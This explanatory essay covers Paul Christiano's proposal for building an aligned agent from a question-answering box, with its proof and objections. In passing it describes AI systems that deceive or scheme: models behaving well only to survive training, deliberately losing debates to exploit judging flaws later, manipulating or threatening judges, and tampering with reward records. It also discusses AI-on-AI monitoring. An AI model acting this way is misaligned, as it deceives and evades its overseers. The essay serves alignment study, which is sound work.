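# Paul Christiano's "Safe AI from question-answering"

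## The steering problem and Christiano's earlier answers to it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people using them want. *Safe AI from question-answering* is a short blog post on this problem by Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist and one of the field's best-known researchers. Christiano supposes that somebody already has a question-answering box, a system that takes a precisely posed yes/no question and returns an answer or a probability. He asks whether a programmer could turn the box into an autonomous agent aligned with human values. He designs an agent that asks the box which decision its user would think best after very long deliberation, and he states a theorem that no rival agent can serve the user better without also being a better question-answerer.

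Christiano warned at the start of the post that it had "minimal new content". He was reframing work he had done elsewhere on a problem he named the steering problem and on two ideas for solving it. The argument is hard to follow without that background.

### Ability and usefulness

Most AI research tries to reproduce human abilities such as prediction, planning and inference. In *The steering problem*, Christiano asked how people would use those abilities once they had them. He defined the problem as using black-box access to human-level abilities to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. This goal is harder to specify than good prediction, which researchers can define exactly and could achieve with unlimited computing power. Nobody can say exactly what it means to be as useful as possible, and more computing power does not help.

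Christiano's example is an AI that has every ability of a good conference organizer and whose owner wants it to run an academic conference. The owner could try to write down what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too many and too varied to list completely. Training the AI to imitate successful organizers would limit it to their level, and it would probably fall short even of that unless someone explained which parts of their behaviour matter and why. The owner could also tell the AI to maximize satisfaction with the conference, but it would then optimize for whatever the evaluation measures. A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost, and a superficial one would lead the AI to design the conference to score well on superficial measures. An equally able human organizer who cared about the event would need none of this.

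Christiano worried more about the same gap at a larger scale. Growth is easy to define, so engineers with human-level black boxes could probably build corporations that run themselves and maximize growth very effectively. If the black boxes cost less than human workers, these corporations could displace ordinary ones, and they could entrench themselves by paying people to protect them or by campaigning to change policy. Christiano feared that if people can maximize only what they can precisely define, the world may fill with machines that build bigger factories and better widgets but serve nothing people value for its own sake.

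Real AI systems have tangled sets of abilities and no simple guarantee of performance. To do theoretical work before such systems exist, Christiano modelled each ability as a black box with a contract that specifies how well it performs but not how it works. A theorist can then reason about a program that uses the box without guessing how engineers will build it. Christiano granted that real abilities will be messier and that many solutions designed for clean components will not carry over. But he argued that the problem is already hard for clean components, which gives some reason to expect it to stay hard for messy ones.

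These contracts compare the question-answerer with a particular human, Hugh. A question-answerer is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. *Safe AI from question-answering* defines this to mean that there is no distribution of questions on which one would expect Hugh to be right more often than the box. The box may well miss a question that Hugh gets right, as long as no one could identify in advance a class of questions on which Hugh would do better. For example, the box would break the contract if it regularly misjudged statements about prime numbers and Hugh did not. The comparison assumes that Hugh can use a reasonably powerful computer.

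All of this concerns competence. A box can meet the contract without having good intentions, or any motives at all.

Question-answerers can differ in the language they accept. Those that take questions in ordinary English, such as whether a third party will win the US presidency, are easier to work with than those that take only exact specifications, such as whether a given program will output 1. Christiano's post requires only that the language be at least as expressive as mathematical notation. The weakest question-answerer it allows is therefore a "math intuition module", which takes a mathematical statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. He builds on this worst case and remarks that a question-answerer that accepted natural language would make everything easier.

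More power does not by itself solve the steering problem. Christiano considered a box that runs any algorithm in a single step, which is in a sense Hugh-level at every precisely stated task. He found it unclear how to get a useful agent even from that, since somebody still has to state the task. The steering problem also covers only part of AI safety. In the forum announcement that accompanied the document, also titled *The steering problem*, he noted that developers might introduce unwanted goals while creating human-level abilities. The steering problem takes the result of that process as given.

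### Defining a goal by what people would conclude

One way to state the task is indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal by what people would conclude under idealized reflection, rather than by listing values directly. The conference owner would replace the list of good features with a description of a process for working out whether a conference is good, and that process's conclusion would define the AI's goal.

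Christiano (2012) tried to make such a description exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which he published on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 21 April 2012. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the control of AI. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", by which he meant that an AI pursuing it without caveats would not obviously bring about terrible consequences. *The steering problem* mentions a formalization of "judgment upon reflection" that can be expressed entirely as an algorithm, starting from experimentally controlled observations of a human's behavior.

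The exactness matters more to the later post than the modest verdict does. A math intuition module has no concept of a user, a wish or a good outcome, but it can estimate the probability that a fully specified algorithm returns 1. If such an algorithm outputs the user's judgment after deliberation (what the user would conclude after thinking for a very long time in a specified imaginary environment), then even the weakest box can accept questions about that judgment.

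Christiano came to stress a practical drawback of using the formalization as an agent's goal. An agent that pursues outcomes needs a standard for judging them, and in the extreme case the imagined judge must be able to evaluate the whole future of the universe. He thought this was far more than any near-term agent would need.

### Agents that seek approval for each action

His alternative is to judge actions rather than outcomes. In *Approval directed agents* he described an agent, Arthur, overseen by Hugh. At each step Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent has no goal of its own about how the world turns out.

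A goal-directed agent picks whatever action best serves its objective, even if nobody else can see why. In chess, a goal-directed player makes the move most likely to win, while Arthur makes the move that Hugh would rate highest. If Hugh could not see the point of a brilliant sacrifice even after long study, Arthur would not play it. Christiano accepted that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

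Using Arthur has advantages over Hugh doing the work himself, mainly because Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. The real Hugh can leave any number of Arthurs running while he does something else. The imagined Hugh can have far more time for each decision than anyone would have in practice, along with powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which branch of the game tree a chess program should explore next. A system that makes billions of such choices a second, each as Hugh would advise after careful thought, could play much better than Hugh does.

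Hugh gains some protection against mistakes in the specification. An agent with an almost correct goal works at cross-purposes to its maker and has a reason to hide the discrepancy. Christiano compared this with an apathetic Hugh who rates actions only superficially. The resulting Arthur would be half-hearted, but people would soon notice and could fix it. Early design choices also don't become permanent, because Arthur will change its own decision procedure whenever Hugh would approve of the change.

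The protection is incomplete because Hugh might rate an action highly only when he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches hard for high ratings could find such actions. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without reintroducing goal-directed behaviour internally, and he called that probably the most important question to follow up.

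How Hugh rates actions also matters. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If the ratings instead reflect how much is at stake, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a fatal one and, say, 0.999 for unnecessary caution, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but staying put has 0.999, so Arthur waits. The agent in *Safe AI from question-answering* has the same problem because it also acts on probabilities of what a better-informed judge would say, and Christiano addresses it in a similar way.

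Arthur does not have to contain a copy of Hugh. A reader of *Recent AI safety work*, a summary Christiano posted to the forum LessWrong, asked how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh's mind. The reply was that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person, just as a goal-directed agent does not simulate the universe. Both make predictions as well as their abilities allow.

### What the post combines

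*Safe AI from question-answering* takes the form of its question from the approval-directed agent. The program asks about each decision as it comes up. The precise definition and extreme length of the deliberation come from the 2012 work. Christiano chose that length even though *Approval directed agents* had leaned toward shorter deliberation. When he wrote out the question for a box with natural language there, he gave Hugh a few hours to answer, and he argued that short periods are safer because a person who thinks for a very long time may come to care about different things. In the question-answering post, the deliberation may include simulating an entire civilization.

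Both ideas use an answerer differently from an older safety proposal. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. This restriction is the safety measure, since people read the answers and decide what to do. The paper judges that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Christiano's answerer is a component of a program that acts on the answers with no person in between, so it does not have this protective role.

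*The steering problem* gives Christiano's reasons for favoring autonomy. Human decision-making with AI assistance works well while the systems are limited, but it scales badly. He imagined a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines, engineers handling individual Google searches, and a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. The problem is worst where machines decide how to direct their own thinking, because those decisions are so numerous and so fast. He also expected operations that need no oversight to outcompete those that do, unless people coordinate to prevent it. The argument for autonomy is strong, but Christiano's agent has no one to read a strange answer and ignore it, as an oracle's owner can, so nearly everything depends on asking the right question.

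### The date of the post

The post is often dated 2016, which is probably too late. Christiano wrote it for his blog on Medium, and the website Arbital later hosted a copy of the blog. The Arbital index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts, including this one, but not in date order. Christiano last edited that page on 2 February 2016, so the post can safely be dated to early 2016 or before. The references in Taylor and colleagues (2016) give dates for six of his Medium posts. The three from September to December 2015 are all on the Arbital list, and the three from January to April 2016 are all missing from it. This suggests that everything on the list dates from 2015 or earlier, though six posts are a small sample.

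Christiano proposed approval-directed agents before he wrote *Safe AI from question-answering*. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, date the proposal to 2014. In *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano listed both that proposal and the steering problem as already written, then asked for which abilities anyone could solve the steering problem. He had at first assumed there were none, but now wanted to try the ideas from *Approval directed agents* on natural-language question-answering, precise question-answering and sequence prediction, which he ranked from easiest to hardest. *Safe AI from question-answering* works out the case of precise questions, so it restates the approval-directed idea under a sharper assumption.

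In other blog posts, Christiano went on to consider abilities closer to those that AI developers actually produce, such as supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *The state of the steering problem* assesses the results. He thought he had "a reasonable candidate solution" for a box that answers any precisely posed question as well as a human, but one that is hard to test, relies on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations, and is difficult to adapt to more realistic abilities.

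## The proposal and its proof

*Safe AI from question-answering* assumes only that the box is never predictably worse than a reference human and that it accepts mathematical statements. The math intuition module is the worst such box because it accepts nothing else. Any richer box also accepts mathematical statements, so a program written for the module will also work with a box that understands English. The drawback of designing for the worst case is that the programmer must express everything in mathematics, including the user. In *Learning and logic*, another post on his blog, Christiano guessed that with enough work people could write a reasonable proxy for their preferences as a logical expression.

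Such an expression would be far too complex to evaluate, but the module only has to estimate its value. Christiano gives the simplified example of a function f that is easy to define but too hard to compute. A good module could still assign a probability to the statement "f(x, y) = 1", much as a mathematician can have an opinion about a conjecture without having a proof. It could also use evidence about the physical world, like the agent in Christiano's example that learns that a calculator is a useful guide to arithmetic.

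### The question the agent asks

The agent can take only two actions, 0 and 1. Before each action, it asks the box which one the user would think best after considering the agent's situation at great length, and it takes the action that the box rates more probable. This restriction is minor because a long string of binary choices can express any message. Three choices are enough to pick one of eight chess moves. A 1,000-character email, at eight bits per character, takes 8,000 choices, and the agent asks the box a new question before each one.

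Christiano makes the question mathematically exact in three steps. He first defines the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, using concrete examples of the person's behavior and a precise rule for learning a model from them. The rule may be impractical. It could require a search through every program up to some enormous length, which no computer would ever finish. It would still specify one definite model, and the box can estimate what that model would do without finding it.

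The programmer next defines "considering at great length" by specifying a simple interactive environment in which the modelled user can think. The user may grow smarter there, develop new branches of science and examine the consequences of each available decision in detail. Nobody runs this process, which only defines an output for the box to estimate.

Finally, the user outputs 0 or 1. To make the proof tractable, Christiano assumes a particular way of choosing. The user gives every possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks an action at random so that

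P(1) − P(0) = (utility if the agent plays 1) − (utility if the agent plays 0).

If playing 1 leads to a utility of 0.9 and playing 0 leads to 0.7, the user outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. If the two actions are equally good, the user outputs each with probability 0.5.

The user deliberates for ages and then acts partly at random so that the probability of each answer reflects the stakes. If the user always named the better action, the agent would have no information about the stakes and would drive across Arthur's bridge despite the 1% risk. Suppose instead that the user finds out during the deliberation whether the bridge will hold and then randomizes, with a utility of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a fatal one and 0.999 for waiting. The user says "cross" with probability 0.5005 if the bridge is sound and 0.0005 if it is about to fall. The box has no information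 about which is the case, so it weights these probabilities by 99% and 1%, which gives about 0.4955. Waiting is now the more probable answer, so the agent waits.

The utilities depend on the agent's later behavior as well as on the state of the world, because the value of a move depends on what the agent does next. They also depend on what it means for an outcome to result from an action, which decision theorists dispute. Christiano noted in *Indirect decision theory* that defining utility as one's verdict after idealized reflection does not settle this question, and he argued that people could delegate it to AI. In the question-answering design, the imagined user deals with it when comparing the two actions during deliberation.

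The user needs to follow the random rule only for the proof. Christiano thought a good outcome was more likely if the user chose how to answer with a deep understanding of what the agent was thinking and how a given way of answering would affect its decision, but this complicates the analysis. Because the user could even direct the agent to rewrite its own code, he held that the design does not commit anyone to bounded utilities or to almost any other philosophical position.

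With a small extension, the proposal also covers agents with a memory. The programmer includes the agent's current stored state in the question, asking what the user would want the agent to do when its state is X. Similar questions determine how the agent should update that state after a new observation. Many situations could leave the agent in state X, so the user has to weigh them all by their probability. Christiano set this complication aside in the proof.

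### The theorem

Let A be Christiano's agent and B be any other AI. Suppose the user follows the random rule, and running B would give higher expected utility than running A, by the user's judgment after deliberation. The theorem is that B then provides a way to draw questions on which B's answers are more likely to be right than A's.

B may work in any way and need not contain a box. Its actions count as its answers, so if B plays 1, it has answered that the user would choose 1. An answer is right if it matches the user's imagined output. Since that output is partly random, even a perfect answerer is right only slightly more than half the time when little is at stake.

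Christiano's own proof takes three sentences. A fuller version starts with a history h, the record of everything that has happened so far in a run. Let V(h) be the expected utility if A makes all the decisions from h onward. Suppose that B is running and has reached h, where B plays b and A would have played a. If b and a are the same, A and B are equally likely to be right. If they differ, the user's random rule gives

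P(B is right) − P(A is right) = V(h, then b) − V(h, then a).

The equation also holds when the actions agree, because both sides are then zero. V(h, then a) equals V(h), since V already assumes that A acts at h. Each difference in accuracy therefore equals the change in V that B's action causes.

Over the whole of B's run, these changes form a telescoping sum. Every value of V between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V at the end of the run minus V at the start. The final value is B's utility, U(B), because by then B has made every decision. The initial value is U(A), because at the start A would make every decision. Chance events also move V, but their effects cancel on average because V is an expected value. The differences in accuracy therefore add up to U(B) − U(A), in expectation.

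Running B and picking one of its decisions at random gives the distribution the theorem calls for. If the run has T decisions, B's chance of being right on that question exceeds A's by (U(B) − U(A))/T.

For example, in a run of two decisions, A always plays 0 and scores 0.5. Playing 1 and then letting A take over scores 0.6. B plays 1 twice and scores 0.8.

| Decision | V after B's action | V after A's action | Gap | P(B is right) | P(A is right) |
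|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The gaps add up to 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. On a randomly chosen decision, B is right with probability 0.575 and A with probability 0.425.

B does not have to be more accurate on every question. Suppose that playing 1 and then letting A take over scores only 0.3, because carrying out half of B's plan is worse than not starting it. B is then right with probability 0.40 on the first decision and 0.75 on the second, against 0.60 and 0.25 for A. The gaps are −0.2 and 0.5, which again add up to 0.3. A's opening move is correct given how A would continue, but its answer to the second question is wrong. If the box answered that question correctly, A would follow a 1 with another 1, so opening with 1 would be worth 0.8 and the right answer to the first question would change.

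Together, the theorem and the competence assumption guarantee that A does at least as well, in expectation, as the reference human would. Let B be that human, making every decision in A's place. If B achieved a higher expected utility than A, the human could also answer the questions in that run more accurately than the box, by naming the action he or she would take. The competence assumption rules this out. Christiano concluded that the design makes optimal use of the question-answerer, provided that the deliberation captures what the user values.

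### The same identity in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, call this calculation the performance difference lemma. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) compares an old and a new policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It defines the advantage of an action as the gain from taking it once and then going back to the old policy. The difference in performance between the policies is proportional to the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states it visits. If A is the old policy and B is the new one, the advantages are the gaps in the table.

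Their version covers endless runs in which later rewards count for less. Christiano needs a version for runs of fixed length, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) describes such versions as ubiquitous in the literature. He adds the user's random rule, which converts an advantage into a difference in accuracy and so turns a fact about rewards into one about answering questions.

Kakade and Langford also warned that the lemma's average runs over the states that the better policy visits, which the current agent may hardly ever see. One of their examples is a chain of states with the goal at the far end, where two of the three actions lead backward. In a chain of length 50, an agent that acts at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until then it has nothing to learn from. They proposed starting the agent from a wide spread of states.

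The same thing happens in the second version of the example above. A never plays 1, so it never encounters the question it would get wrong. It could answer every question in its own runs correctly and still score 0.5 when 0.8 was available. Christiano avoids this difficulty by assuming that the box matches the human on every distribution of questions, including those that only a rival would encounter. Testing the box on A's own questions would not establish that.

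### What an average leaves out

The guarantee is relative to the box's skill and to the user's imagined verdict. If the reference human would run a power grid badly, an agent whose box is no better than that human may run it badly too. If the deliberation ended in a terrible judgment, the theorem would still hold, and the agent would make the best possible use of the box to carry out that judgment.

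The competence assumption also has no margin for error. If the box falls short of the human's accuracy by up to ε per question, the shortfalls add up in the same way as the gaps, so the agent can lose as much as Tε in utility over T decisions. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so for a million decisions the guarantee is empty unless ε is below one in a million, and limiting the loss to 0.01 requires an ε of at most one in a hundred million. At eight bits per character, a million decisions produce only 125,000 characters of text, about the length of a short book.

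An average shortfall of one in a million can arise in very different ways. The agent might choose the worse action every time, with a millionth of the total utility at stake in each decision. Or it might match the human on 999,999 decisions and fail on the one where all the utility is at stake. The total loss is the same, but the single failure is much harder to find in advance and can't be predicted from the agent's excellent record on the other decisions.

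Christiano acknowledged the problem in *The state of the steering problem*, where he wrote that his solutions assumed either that a system's training errors were very small or came mostly at the start, or that there was no small set of "make or break" decisions. He asked whether anyone could design algorithms that survive a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments. He added that such failures could be correlated across AIs, which would make one system a poor safeguard against another's errors.

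He discussed the timing of errors further in *Handling adversarial errors*, which is about systems that learn from feedback. Theorists can often prove that a learner will make few mistakes in total, but they can't prove when it will make them. The total can also be misleading if it counts only the mistakes that people correct. If people review a random 1% of decisions, the learner makes about a hundred bad decisions for each one they correct, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions.

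In one of his examples, an AI has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The training procedure checks the answer by splitting the range in two and comparing it with the AI's answers for the two halves. It then picks one half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a single number, which a person can check. If the AI's only error is to classify 1 as prime, its final answer is wrong, but the check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the error.

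Christiano also described two ways errors might come at the worst time, though he called both outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only because doing so helps it survive selection, and the model might change its behavior once selection ended. Or an AI might take seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation and behave strangely when it expected the simulation to end. Neither case need be fatal if a system can withstand a few failures and keep learning from them. The question-answering agent cannot recover this way, because nobody ever observes the verdicts its box is meant to predict.

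The guarantee is more useful where no single decision matters much. Christiano later called such situations "low stakes" in *Low-stakes alignment*. In these situations, people care only about a system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If none of a million decisions can change the utility by more than a millionth, an agent with an ordinary error rate, choosing the worse action in 1% of them, loses at most 0.01, which is tolerable.

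*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) accounts for irreparable errors in the objective it gives an agent making high-stakes decisions. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over the whole run. One certain catastrophe makes the product zero, and a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million decisions leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, on the assumption that an action the mentor considers safe is probably also safe in similar situations. Christiano's agent could also stop and ask for help, but only if the box predicted that the user would want it to, and that prediction could also be wrong.

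## Objections to relying on an imagined deliberation

The theorem assumes that the imagined user's verdict is good. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano saw one major problem with this assumption. The problem has several parts, all of which arise because nobody can ever run the deliberation.

### What nobody can observe

The programmer writes down a model of the user and an imaginary environment, but cannot check whether the two together produce sensible verdicts. A trial in which a real person deliberates for a week might expose some mistakes, but it would reveal little about deliberation on the scale Christiano imagined.

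The user's experiences during the deliberation would be completely unlike ordinary life, so the imagined person may come to differ from the real one. Christiano's example is a user who becomes convinced that they are in a simulation and starts behaving erratically. It would be reasonable for the user to suspect this, since they would be in an artificial environment with implausible resources and would have been asked to output 0 or 1.

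Christiano met a version of this problem in a design that involves a real person. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that starts with a very powerful predictor and a log of questions with the person's answers. The program usually just predicts what the person would say. One time in a hundred, it also draws a random string as a question, asks the person to answer it and adds both to the log. Nearly all random strings are garbage, so the predictor could get every meaningful question wrong and still have an excellent record. The person might also handle a meaningful question badly. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and gets a sensible question about scientific method will correctly conclude that something fishy is going on, and nobody can test what they would do next. Christiano linked this closely to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised about his earlier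 definition of enlightened judgment.

Christiano's remedy was to have the predictor also learn which questions come up in use, and to draw the training questions from its predictions. The person then sees the same kinds of question in training as in use and has no special reason for suspicion. But this requires a real person who answers real questions, which the question-answering agent doesn't have.

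The agent has no training data for the questions that matter, because nobody can check their answers. Developers could train a box on statements they can check, such as the outputs of short programs, and hope that its skill carries over to a computation containing ages of human thought. Christiano accepted that this transfer might not happen. The competence assumption hides this difficulty because it also covers the questions that nobody can check. Christiano also said that a question-answering box may not be the kind of AI people are likely to get, because many approaches rely on finding strategies that work well empirically.

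### Whether failure would be harmless

Christiano found these problems troubling but did not consider them deal-breakers. He thought that if the system failed, it would probably do so harmlessly, by not working, and that success was more likely than a malignant failure.

Christiano gave no argument for this in the post, but the fact that the agent acts through binary choices lends it some support. A user who has become erratic gives answers unrelated to the agent's situation. If the agent were writing an email, those answers would produce gibberish. A harmful email would require thousands of wrong answers that fit together, which is very unlikely without a consistent purpose behind them.

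The agent always takes the more probable action, so even an unlikely purpose can decide what it does when the other answers are random. Suppose the box assigns a 99% chance that the user is answering at random and a 1% chance that somebody else controls the user and wants a 1. The probability of a 1 is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505, and the agent plays 1. If the box can detect such small differences, the 1% case could determine the whole email. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance that the user is sane and well-meaning could determine it instead. The failure is therefore harmless only if no hostile purpose remains once the random answers cancel out.

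A blackmailer might supply such a purpose. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post, concerns an objection to Christiano's 2012 definition that he reportedly agreed was serious. The post omits the details because they involve "basilisks", ideas that supposedly expose people to a threat just by being thought through, which the forum did not allow people to discuss. The comments discuss blackmail. For the question-answering agent, the worry is presumably that the user, with ages to think and vast computing power, works out that some distant agent would punish them unless they give the answers it wants. If the user gives in, their answers would be coherent but would serve the blackmailer.

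One commenter replied that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI that reason about other agents, wherever those AIs get their goals. Another argued that the people in the deliberation could notice any problem that critics notice today and refuse to bargain until they understood bargaining. The second reply is reasonable, but it depends on the user staying careful throughout, including at the start, when the user knows no more than people do now.

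### Which program is the user?

The answers could also serve somebody else's purpose if the formal definition picks out the wrong program. Countless programs fit any finite set of examples of a person's behavior, and they can still differ on what the person would conclude after a million years of thought. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that defining "the user" seems to amount to understanding how learning works. He expected goal-directed designs to face the same problem.

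A natural rule is to favor the simplest programs that reproduce the examples. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, makes this rule exact by halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign", as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the core of the argument is that many of the programs contain agents with preferences, and those agents have a reason and the means to influence the predictions.

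*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains the argument with an imaginary universe, Adversaria, whose physical laws take few bits to write down. Intelligent life evolves there and simulates other worlds from the viewpoint of important decision-makers. The simulations match the real data until an important decision has been made, and then Adversaria's inhabitants change what happens in them. Anyone who uses the universal prior to predict the consequences of a decision would have to account for the possibility of such simulations.

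Such a program can compete with the true explanation because that explanation is also long. It must specify the laws of physics and then single out one planet and one sensor from everything in the universe. The inhabitants of Adversaria care only about places where somebody makes decisions, so their program can omit most of the description needed to single out the planet and sensor.

In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano stressed that trying to influence the prior could carry only a small penalty. A civilization might decide at random, with a probability of 1%, to devote itself to this. The penalty would be about seven bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of roughly a hundred. His critic replied that the inhabitants cannot know which events in their universe the program outputs. The critic's toy model has 80 output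 instructions with three options each, which gives about 10^38 combinations, and intelligence does not help anyone guess the right one. Christiano answered that the inhabitants could write their message in many places at once. He also argued that a rule for reading off one particular camera on Earth would be at least as unlikely.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* ends with the guess that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power and care about influencing other universes. Its program would also lose weight as data accumulated without interference. This last point is little reassurance in the case of Christiano's user, because people could collect examples of the user's ordinary behavior for decades without observing any of the deliberation. A program that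 departs from the user's behavior only during the deliberation would never make a visible error.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a similar case where people use the prior to predict what a human in a sealed room will output after thinking for a year. The predictor receives the human's real output when the year ends, but Christiano's agent never gets such a correction. A better box would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong program's output more accurately.

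### Whether the verdict deserves authority

Even if the definition picks out the right person and nobody interferes, a user today may wonder why they should accept the verdict. One popular view in metaethics holds that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value, but it is hard to say which idealization counts. Somebody who studies history before philosophy may end up with different values from somebody who studies philosophy first, and the designer of the environment would have to choose the order. The user's present opinions about how to deliberate are a questionable guide, since deliberation is supposed to correct them. The user's final opinions cannot settle the matter either, because people who have been successfully indoctrinated are also glad that they went through it.

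*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning people endorse from the reasoning they ought to endorse. People distrust conclusions they reach when drunk, exhausted or dreaming. An AI that searched for the conclusion they would endorse most strongly would probably find a flaw in how they decide what to endorse. The post assumes that no simple rule captures good reasoning and proposes that people and AI systems improve their standards together. In Christiano's design, the imagined user would have to improve those standards, and real people could not correct the result.

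Christiano raised a related doubt in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where a person can break a question into parts and consult their own considered judgment about each. A four-year-old with that help would still play terrible chess and have nothing sensible to say about political economy, and adults might fall short in a similar way on harder questions. He thought there was a good chance they would not, because adults know to ask how they should approach a question. An adult with the same help would probably play perfect chess. He left the matter more open in *The state of the steering problem*, where he asked whether adults can really know that they are on the right side of a "magical threshold" if a method fails for young children or a dog.

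All of Christiano's solutions count a judgment as mistaken only if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. An AI that uses this standard might detect that people are making a mistake and still disregard it. The alternative is to study what caused the judgment and work out what the person really wanted. Christiano found this intuitively more promising, but he could not see how to make it work even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time.

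### Judging with only what the AI knows

*Abstract approval-direction* proposes an approach that would avoid most of these difficulties by requiring much less deliberation. Someone judging outcomes may have to evaluate the whole future, but Christiano argued that someone judging actions needs to know only what the AI knows.

Christiano's example is an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose its evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A, but a user who reflected for long enough would learn that it is in box B. The AI cannot foresee that discovery, so it predicts with 70% confidence that the user will choose A, and it takes A. A user who had only the AI's evidence would also have chosen A, so the longer reflection makes no difference to what the AI does.

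If shorter reflection is enough, people can actually do it, with help from AI systems, and use their judgments as training data. Christiano thought this took the approach from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today". Using real reflection answers the objections in his post fairly directly, because people can observe the judge, the judge lives in the ordinary world, and the AI can train on the kind of question it will face.

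He also argued that judging actions makes an AI easier to correct. If its user tells it to shut down, the AI does so as long as the user would approve of shutting down, even if it believes it could serve the user better by continuing to run. The user might make an exception in an extreme case, but would consider how much the AI really knows.

The drawback is that the judge must now understand what the AI understands. Christiano imagined people working with existing AI systems for about a week, and he called it a "big open question" whether they would then be well enough informed. The simulation problem also remains in another form, because a system that learns to predict its own observations may have trouble if most copies of it exist in simulations where something different happens. Powerful groups might run such simulations to influence it.

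### The turn to reinforcement learning

Besides his candidate solution for a question-answerer, Christiano assessed two others in *The state of the steering problem*. He called his solution for a very powerful predictor "promising but unsatisfying". People could test it thoroughly and train the predictor directly on important predictions, but few predictors would be powerful enough. He called his solution for reinforcement learning and supervised learning only "superficially plausible", and had little idea whether it would work.

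Christiano nevertheless turned to the case where his solution was weakest, because a solution that worked there would also work under almost any other reasonable assumption about AI. *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* describes the reinforcement-learning version. A learner receives a numerical reward in each of a series of episodes. It counts as human-level if its total reward is almost as large as a particular human would have earned in the same episodes. The shortfall, called regret, measures how much reward the learner loses while it is still learning.

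Christiano called the ability to build an effective reinforcement learner "almost a non-assumption". An algorithm that performs well across many real-world environments should also perform well when somebody divides its work into episodes and scores each one. So if people can build any kind of powerful AI, they can probably build an effective reinforcement learner, but they might never build a box that answers every precise question as well as a human.

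Christiano made one assumption he considered optimistic, that the learner maximizes the reward in each episode independently. It should never accept a poor score in one episode to score better in a later one. He thought this was realistic because most existing algorithms either worked this way or needed only trivial changes to do so, and developers could often reset the learner between episodes.

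### Answers that manipulate the judge

A real judge can be tested but can also be influenced by the AI. In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano called this influence the most obvious problem with his proposal. To raise its score, the AI might exploit the judge's biases, threaten to retaliate against a low rating or break into the computer that records the reward. Judging a plan before anyone carries it out removes some of these opportunities. But *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that an AI could still design a proposal so that merely reading it distorts the judge's opinion, a problem some researchers considered serious enough to rule out the approach.

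Christiano's main defense was to have other AI systems look for manipulation and warn the judge, with still safer systems checking them. This works only if pointing out an exploit is easier than carrying it out. The system giving the warning might need less time to think or a shorter message, or it might convince a more cautious judge. It would only have to identify a weakness that should not be there, without working out the whole attack. For example, an AI could warn that a proposal relies on an unexplained appeal to fear without knowing what the appeal would make the judge do.

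Christiano was optimistic mainly because he had not come across any possible error that was harder to point out than to exploit. This is weak evidence, because people would be least likely to notice the exploits that are hardest to point out. He accepted that the question might stay open until there was empirical evidence.

Christiano also suggested giving an AI safe opportunities to cheat. Developers could hold debates in which one side has more time or information but must defend an obviously false claim. If that side won, they would have found a flaw in the judging with little harm done. A learner that maximizes reward in each episode independently would win and reveal the flaw. A learner that also optimizes for later episodes might lose on purpose so that it could exploit the flaw when more was at stake. This defense therefore depends on Christiano's optimistic assumption that the learner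 treats each episode independently.

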